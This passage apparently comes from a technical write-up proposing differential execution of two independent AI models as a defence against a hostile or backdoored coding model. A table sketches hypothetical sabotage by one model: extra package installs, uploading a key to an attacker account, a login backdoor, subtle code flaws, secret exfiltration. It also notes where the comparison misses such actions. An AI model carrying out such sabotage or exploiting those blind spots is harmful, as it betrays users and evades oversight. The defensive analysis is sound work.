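(E_A \ E_B) ∪ (E_B \ E_A)

All three approaches to the build should end with example-package installed, so they would largely cancel out. The table, which is derived from the design and not from an experiment, shows how this could work if only model A were hostile.

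| What model A does | What the comparison could reveal |
|---|---|
| Installs PLACEHOLDER-PACKAGE as well | An extra package |
| Uploads a key to the attacker's account on code.example | An extra upload, if the list includes accounts as well as hosts |
| Changes the login code to accept PLACEHOLDER-PASSWORD | An unexpected change, since fixing the build shouldn't affect the login code |
| Adds a subtle flaw to code that both models had to rewrite | Probably nothing useful, because the two versions would differ anyway |
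| Reads a secret, which the client sends to A's endpoint | At most an extra file read, after the secret has leaked |

The policy engine and sandbox in the earlier example both allowed the login change, but a comparison could detect it without a rule about login code.

Honest runs will still differ in some effects. One model might update an old package that the other leaves alone, so a difference should lead to a review, not an automatic block. Comparing only two models also doesn't show which one is at fault.

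The models need to be independent, and using different providers doesn't guarantee that. Two providers may offer models built from the same backdoored base, and a single router could forge the same call from both. Wang and colleagues found that three fine-tuned models from one developer resembled their different base models more than each other in their choice of tools. A user should therefore look for different base models as well as different providers and network paths. Even then, both models might obey the same malicious instruction on a web page.

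Running every task twice roughly doubles the cost and lets a second provider read the project. The trial copies also need strict network limits and no real credentials, or a hostile model could do damage during the trial. Some actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, can't safely run in a trial. For these, the client could compare the proposed recipient and amount, but the email's wording would differ even between two honest models.
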